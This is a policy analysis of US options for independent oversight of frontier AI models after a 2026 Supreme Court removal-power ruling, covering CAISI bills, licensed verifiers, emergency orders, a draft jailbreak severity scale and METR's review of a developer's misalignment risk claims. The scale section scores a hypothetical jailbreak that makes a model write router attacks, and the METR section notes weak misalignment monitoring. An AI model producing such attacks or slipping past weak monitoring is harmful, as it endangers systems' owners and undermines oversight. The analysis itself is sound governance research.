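The Supreme Court settled much of the legal question on 29 June 2026. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Trump had dismissed her because her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. By six votes to three, the justices ruled for the president. The majority opinion in Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) reasons roughly as follows:

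1. The Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone.
2. Officials who use that power act on the president's behalf.
3. Voters can hold the president responsible for those officials only if the president can dismiss them.
4. The FTC makes binding rules, penalises companies and sues them, which are all uses of executive power.
5. Congress therefore cannot restrict the president's right to dismiss FTC commissioners.

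The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that independent agencies had relied on for 90 years. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the ruling unsettled more than a century of law and practice. The majority replied that removing agencies from the president's control does not remove them from politics, and often makes them more obedient to Congress. The same could happen to an AI tester, so legal independence would not guarantee its neutrality.

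The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection in another ruling that day. It also left room for agencies that use no executive power. The majority wrote that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work, and cited an earlier decision that treats "investigative and informative" powers as possible aids to legislation.

This distinction affects which kind of body could referee an AI dispute. The NRC licenses reactors, makes rules and fines companies, so its commissioners have probably lost their protection. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that critics expect the ruling to be used against the NRC. The NTSB is harder to place because it mainly investigates and recommends, but it also hears appeals from pilots whose licenses the FAA has suspended, which looks more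 like executive work.

A body that only tested AI models and reported the results would have a better claim to protection than the NRC. But if it worked for the Commerce Secretary, a court could decide that it was helping carry out export law and was therefore executive too. Its position would be safer if it worked for Congress, as GAO does. GAO's head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. Because Congress can remove him, the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that he cannot exercise executive power, so an AI tester on this model could publish findings but not restrict a model. It might also struggle to get classified information from the intelligence agencies.

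The ruling did not decide how far the president's power to dismiss officials extends below an agency's leadership. The Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling may affect civil servants' protection against dismissal, but for now a career scientist at a testing body is harder to dismiss than its director.

### What a statute can still guarantee

Congress can still regulate how an agency works, even where it can no longer protect the person in charge. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, and it lists Senate confirmation, quorums and supermajority votes among the remaining options. For a US testing body, the possible guarantees look roughly like this:

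| Guarantee | Legal position after *Slaughter* | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The president can remove the head only for misconduct | Probably invalid if the body issues rules or penalties; uncertain if it only tests and reports | The president dismisses the head anyway and the lawsuit takes too long |
| The Senate must confirm the head | Sound | The president leaves the post empty or uses an acting head |
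| Decisions need a quorum or votes from both parties | Probably sound | Vacancies or disagreements stop all decisions |
| The body must publish its findings, minus classified details | Probably sound | Officials classify too much or delay publication |
| A named official must accept or reject each finding in public by a deadline | Probably sound | The body loses the ability to issue findings |
| The body has a right to the models and records it needs | Probably sound | Officials or companies refuse, and nobody enforces the right |
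| The body must report every refusal to Congress | Probably sound | Congress does nothing |

The duty to publish is probably the most valuable of these, because a published report stays public even if the director is dismissed. It works best if the finding must be published when it reaches the secretary, or within a few days. The president could still dismiss the director during testing. The Justice Department has also long argued that Congress cannot make executive officials send it reports that their superiors have not had a chance to review. A court might therefore allow a short review but not an indefinite one.

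Someone must also be able to enforce a publication duty. Federal law already lets people sue over some actions that an agency has unlawfully withheld, and Congress could expressly give developers the right to sue if a testing body failed to publish on time. Judges would only have to decide whether the body had missed its deadline, not whether the model was safe. The law that keeps most challenges to export controls out of court might not apply, because the lawsuit would concern the missing report rather than the controls.

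Quorum rules stop one party's appointees from acting alone, but at the DNFSB they also let vacancies keep the whole board from advising. Congress could avoid this by allowing the senior career scientist to issue findings whenever seats are empty. The secretary would have the same duty to answer them.

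## Proposals for a more independent arbiter

### A legal basis for CAISI

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write CAISI into law, so that no president could abolish it without Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill with bipartisan support on 18 June 2026, six days after the Fable 5 shutdown. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later.

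The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice CAISI's regular budget. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million in an amendment that he withdrew, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer traces the lower figure to a House rule that capped the amount at $20 million. The committee also gave the center more duties, including work on standards for AI agents and on AI systems that do AI research by themselves.

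Transformer argues that a legal basis would help CAISI attract talent and protect it from political influence. The second claim is doubtful. In 2026 the White House pushed out a director, and officials stopped the center's reports on American models and planned to move its senior staff. None of this required abolishing the center, so a statute would prevent such steps only if it set rules for appointments, publication and reporting lines. The committee's summary of the bill mentions no such rules.

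The bill also calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or into an agency of its own within the department. Both options would leave the Commerce Secretary in charge. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered the Energy, State or Defense departments instead, because Commerce's job of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. But Energy Department officials have withheld information from the board that Congress created to check on their nuclear sites, and the Defense Department has been fighting Anthropic in court.

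None of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In mid-November the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), still listed the committee vote as that bill's last action. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. A Senate bill that would also authorize CAISI would give it the weaker role of developing voluntary standards and benchmarks with industry, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).

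### Licensed private verifiers

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also drafted a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act. It would give CAISI $100 million a year for three years, plus industry fees, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Large developers would have to hire a private "independent verification organization," licensed by CAISI, to check whether they follow their own safety plans and whether those plans are good enough. Transformer notes that the draft would move CAISI out of NIST, though not out of Commerce, and that developers could ignore their verifiers' recommendations.

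The sponsors never introduced the full draft. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which most Democrats thought too broad. Some Republicans also objected, and Representative Chip Roy called overriding state laws a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part on verifiers as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with three sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two committees that day as the latest action. Under this version, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, would issue the licenses instead of CAISI.

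Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers the bill the most promising proposal so far because it does not fix detailed technical standards in law. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, also supports the bill and welcomes competition between verifiers, which could improve their methods.

Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a verifier. The verifier would have a right of access to systems, staff and unredacted records, and would have to disclose any limits on that access. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

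The developer would choose its verifier and presumably pay it. The bill forbids result-based payment for a different kind of auditor, who checks only whether a developer follows its own plan, but it leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to later regulations. Without strict rules, a developer could replace a demanding verifier with a more lenient one, and the competition that Fathom welcomes would make this easier.

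The licensing rules create the opposite incentive, because a verifier can lose its license if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate protection, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Reporting too many problems is therefore safer for a verifier than reporting too few. The bill also requires verifiers to be independent from the AI industry but not from the government. In a dispute between the Commerce Department and a developer, the verifier would depend on the developer for its fee and on the department for its license.

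The bill defines adequate protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier can measure the risk, but it would also have to decide whether the benefits justify that risk, which is a political judgment.

### Emergency orders with deadlines

The FRONTIER Act also sets out a procedure for taking a dangerous model off the market:

1. The Commerce Secretary can issue a provisional order at once, without a technical assessment, after a preliminary finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
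2. The order must explain how the risk arises and what would get the order lifted. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The developer receives all the information behind the order, and the Secretary must show that the evidence is adequate.
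4. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order needs written reasons, which the Secretary must publish with any necessary redactions, and lasts 90 days unless the Secretary renews it on new findings.
5. A federal court in Washington can review a final order. It cannot review a provisional one before then, except on constitutional grounds.

Anthropic would have been better off under these rules in June, because it would have known the conditions for getting Fable 5 back. But the controls lasted only 18 days, so they could have ended before the deadline for a hearing decision and before any court could review the order. The Secretary would have had to send Congress the order within three days, but the public would have seen only the reasons for lifting it.

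The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, would also run the hearing. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice, and CAISI has no role in the procedure. A final order requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary has already published methods for making one, so the Secretary could avoid an awkward test result by not publishing any.

The procedure would be the only lawful way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent some uses of export controls, but perhaps not the one in June, when Commerce justified the controls partly by citing a risk from foreign military intelligence.

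Anthropic's best argument, that eight weaker models could write the same exploit, might not have helped it. The bill excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another general-purpose AI model, so evidence about the weaker models would not meet that exclusion. Anthropic could still have argued that help with writing the exploit was "publicly available", which matters under another part of the definition.

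### A common scale for jailbreaks

After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic proposed that developers and governments rate jailbreaks on a common scale. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its Glasswing programme, and has invited other companies to join. The draft has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
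- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could get hold of the technique.

Anthropic's outline describes low and high scores but gives no numbers. Suppose each criterion is scored from 1 to 5, and a researcher has found a jailbreak that makes a model write working attacks on a common office router. Everyone agrees on the facts. The jailbroken model succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts, and a weaker model that anyone can use succeeds in one of 20. The jailbreak works for three of the ten kinds of attack tested. An expert needed two weeks to develop the prompt, but it now works on the first or second try. Nobody else has the prompt, although it adapts a trick that is already online.

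Two honest evaluators could score this finding very differently:

| Criterion | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2: a weaker model can already do it | 4: success is 12 times as frequent |
| Breadth | 2: it fails on seven of ten kinds of attack | 3: the three that work are enough for a real break-in |
| Ease of weaponization | 2: it took an expert two weeks | 5: anyone with the prompt can use it immediately |
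| Discoverability | 1: only the researcher has it | 4: others will probably adapt the same trick |
| Total | 7 out of 20 | 16 out of 20 |

If a score of 12 triggered an emergency response, A would send the finding to the routine queue and B would alert the chief executive immediately. The evaluators disagree most on the last two criteria, ease of weaponization and discoverability. For ease of weaponization, Anthropic's outline gives a low score to a jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries, and a high score to one that works on a single prompt. This jailbreak took skill to develop, but using it takes none. For discoverability, a technique scores low if finding it takes specialist knowledge and high if it is already available online. The prompt for this jailbreak is secret, but the underlying technique is publicly known.

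The method of combining the scores also matters, and Anthropic's outline has no rule for it. B's total is a little over twice A's, but if the evaluators multiplied their scores instead of adding them, B's result would be 240 and A's would be 8.

More precise instructions would narrow the gap. They could specify the weaker models to use for comparison, fix the number of attempts, and include a set of past jailbreaks with agreed scores. But in the Fable 5 dispute, the two sides disagreed about the facts behind the first two criteria, so someone would still have had to run the tests.

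The companies drafting the scale sell the AI models it would be used to judge. They know the subject well, and a scale that missed dangerous jailbreaks would eventually hurt them too. But the definition of capability gain favours Anthropic's argument in June that a jailbreak is minor if weaker models can do the same thing. The definition also means that scores will fall as ordinary models improve. A jailbreak that produces a serious attack on a hospital would score lower once several models on the market could produce such an attack, although the hospital would be no safer.

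Anthropic describes the scale as a work in progress and wants industry-wide rules to become law. A testing body could keep the four criteria but write the scoring instructions itself, which would give developers less control over the result.

### Auditors under the White House accord

The White House has obtained a promise of outside auditors without waiting for Congress. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

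The companies will therefore choose their auditors up to a month before anyone has to settle the standards. They will presumably also pay the auditors, and it is unclear how much the auditors will see or publish. An auditor of internal controls would mainly check whether a company follows sound procedures. This could help in a dispute, for example by confirming that the company kept the logs of a jailbreak, but it would not establish how dangerous the jailbreak was.

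### What a private reviewer can see

METR, which evaluates AI models, is a better example of what a private reviewer can contribute. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals it did not intend.

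METR's best guess was that the claim of low risk was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Because the models' capabilities are rising quickly, the reason the risk was low was the most useful part of this finding, and a reviewer who reported only whether the risk was low would have left it out.

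Access to examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But outsiders cannot check METR's reading of those examples, and METR depended on Anthropic's willingness to share them.

A company's rules for employees also influence what a reviewer learns. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated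 with METR. He also said that talking to METR was part of his job.

The public evidence cannot settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to control what its staff share, since a careless message could expose a working jailbreak. But employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably tell it less. The FRONTIER Act would help by giving verifiers a right to speak to staff. The whistleblower protection in the draft Great American AI Act covers employees who lawfully report a violation of federal AI law, so an employee who told an evaluator about a weak but legal safeguard might not qualify.

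### Research centers as outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed two changes to the executive order of 2 June, which set up the voluntary review before release. Neither would need a new law, and the administration does not appear to have adopted either.

The first proposal is for the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from research centers that already work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The assessors would check the classified tests for errors, and government agencies would still make the final decision. These centers have secure buildings and staff with relevant experience. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

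The assessors depend on money from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, the agency whose tests they would check. The proposal therefore protects against technical mistakes and industry pressure much better than against government pressure. Congress could reduce the problem by having another agency choose and pay the assessors.

The Federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that receive a new model early. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does, such as running critical infrastructure. A company that officials had left out could then at least argue that it qualified. This would make access fairer, but it would not settle whether a model is safe to release.

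### Speed and accountability to voters

Critics can object that a separate body would be slower than a cabinet secretary and that voters could not remove the people who run it. The Federation concedes that an extra assessor takes time and money.

However, a separate assessor need not delay an urgent restriction if the government can act first and hear from the assessor afterwards. Any delay then hurts the developer and its customers. Under the FRONTIER Act, they could wait up to 40 days for a hearing decision, a long time to go without a model they rely on. An assessor already familiar with the model could report much sooner than one starting from nothing.

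The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) goes further and describes private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Private verifiers may well hire staff and adopt new methods faster, but the FRONTIER Act's ordinary timetable is not especially quick. Once a verifier decides that an earlier approval no longer holds, it has seven days to report this, the developer has seven days to respond, and the verifier has seven more to judge the response. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

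Nobody would answer to voters for a wrong decision by a private verifier or a protected board, which is a good reason not to let either decide whether a model stays on sale. The FRONTIER Act leaves that decision with the Secretary, but the verifiers would still weigh benefits against risks, and the bill shields them from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Trahan's office argues that state attorneys general, most of whom are elected, would provide another check because they could receive the verifiers' reports and take developers to court. The attorneys general could not, however, overrule a federal emergency order.

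The objection is weaker against a body that only tests and reports, because voters could use its findings to judge the secretary's decision. It would still take some power from elected officials. For example, if the body reported that a jailbreak was trivial, a secretary with secret intelligence to the contrary would find it politically difficult to restrict the model.

The secretary would still decide whether to accept or reject each finding, but would have to do so publicly, as the energy secretary must, and explain the decision. If the explanation relies on secret intelligence, Congress could receive it in a classified annex, as the FRONTIER Act already allows for emergency orders.
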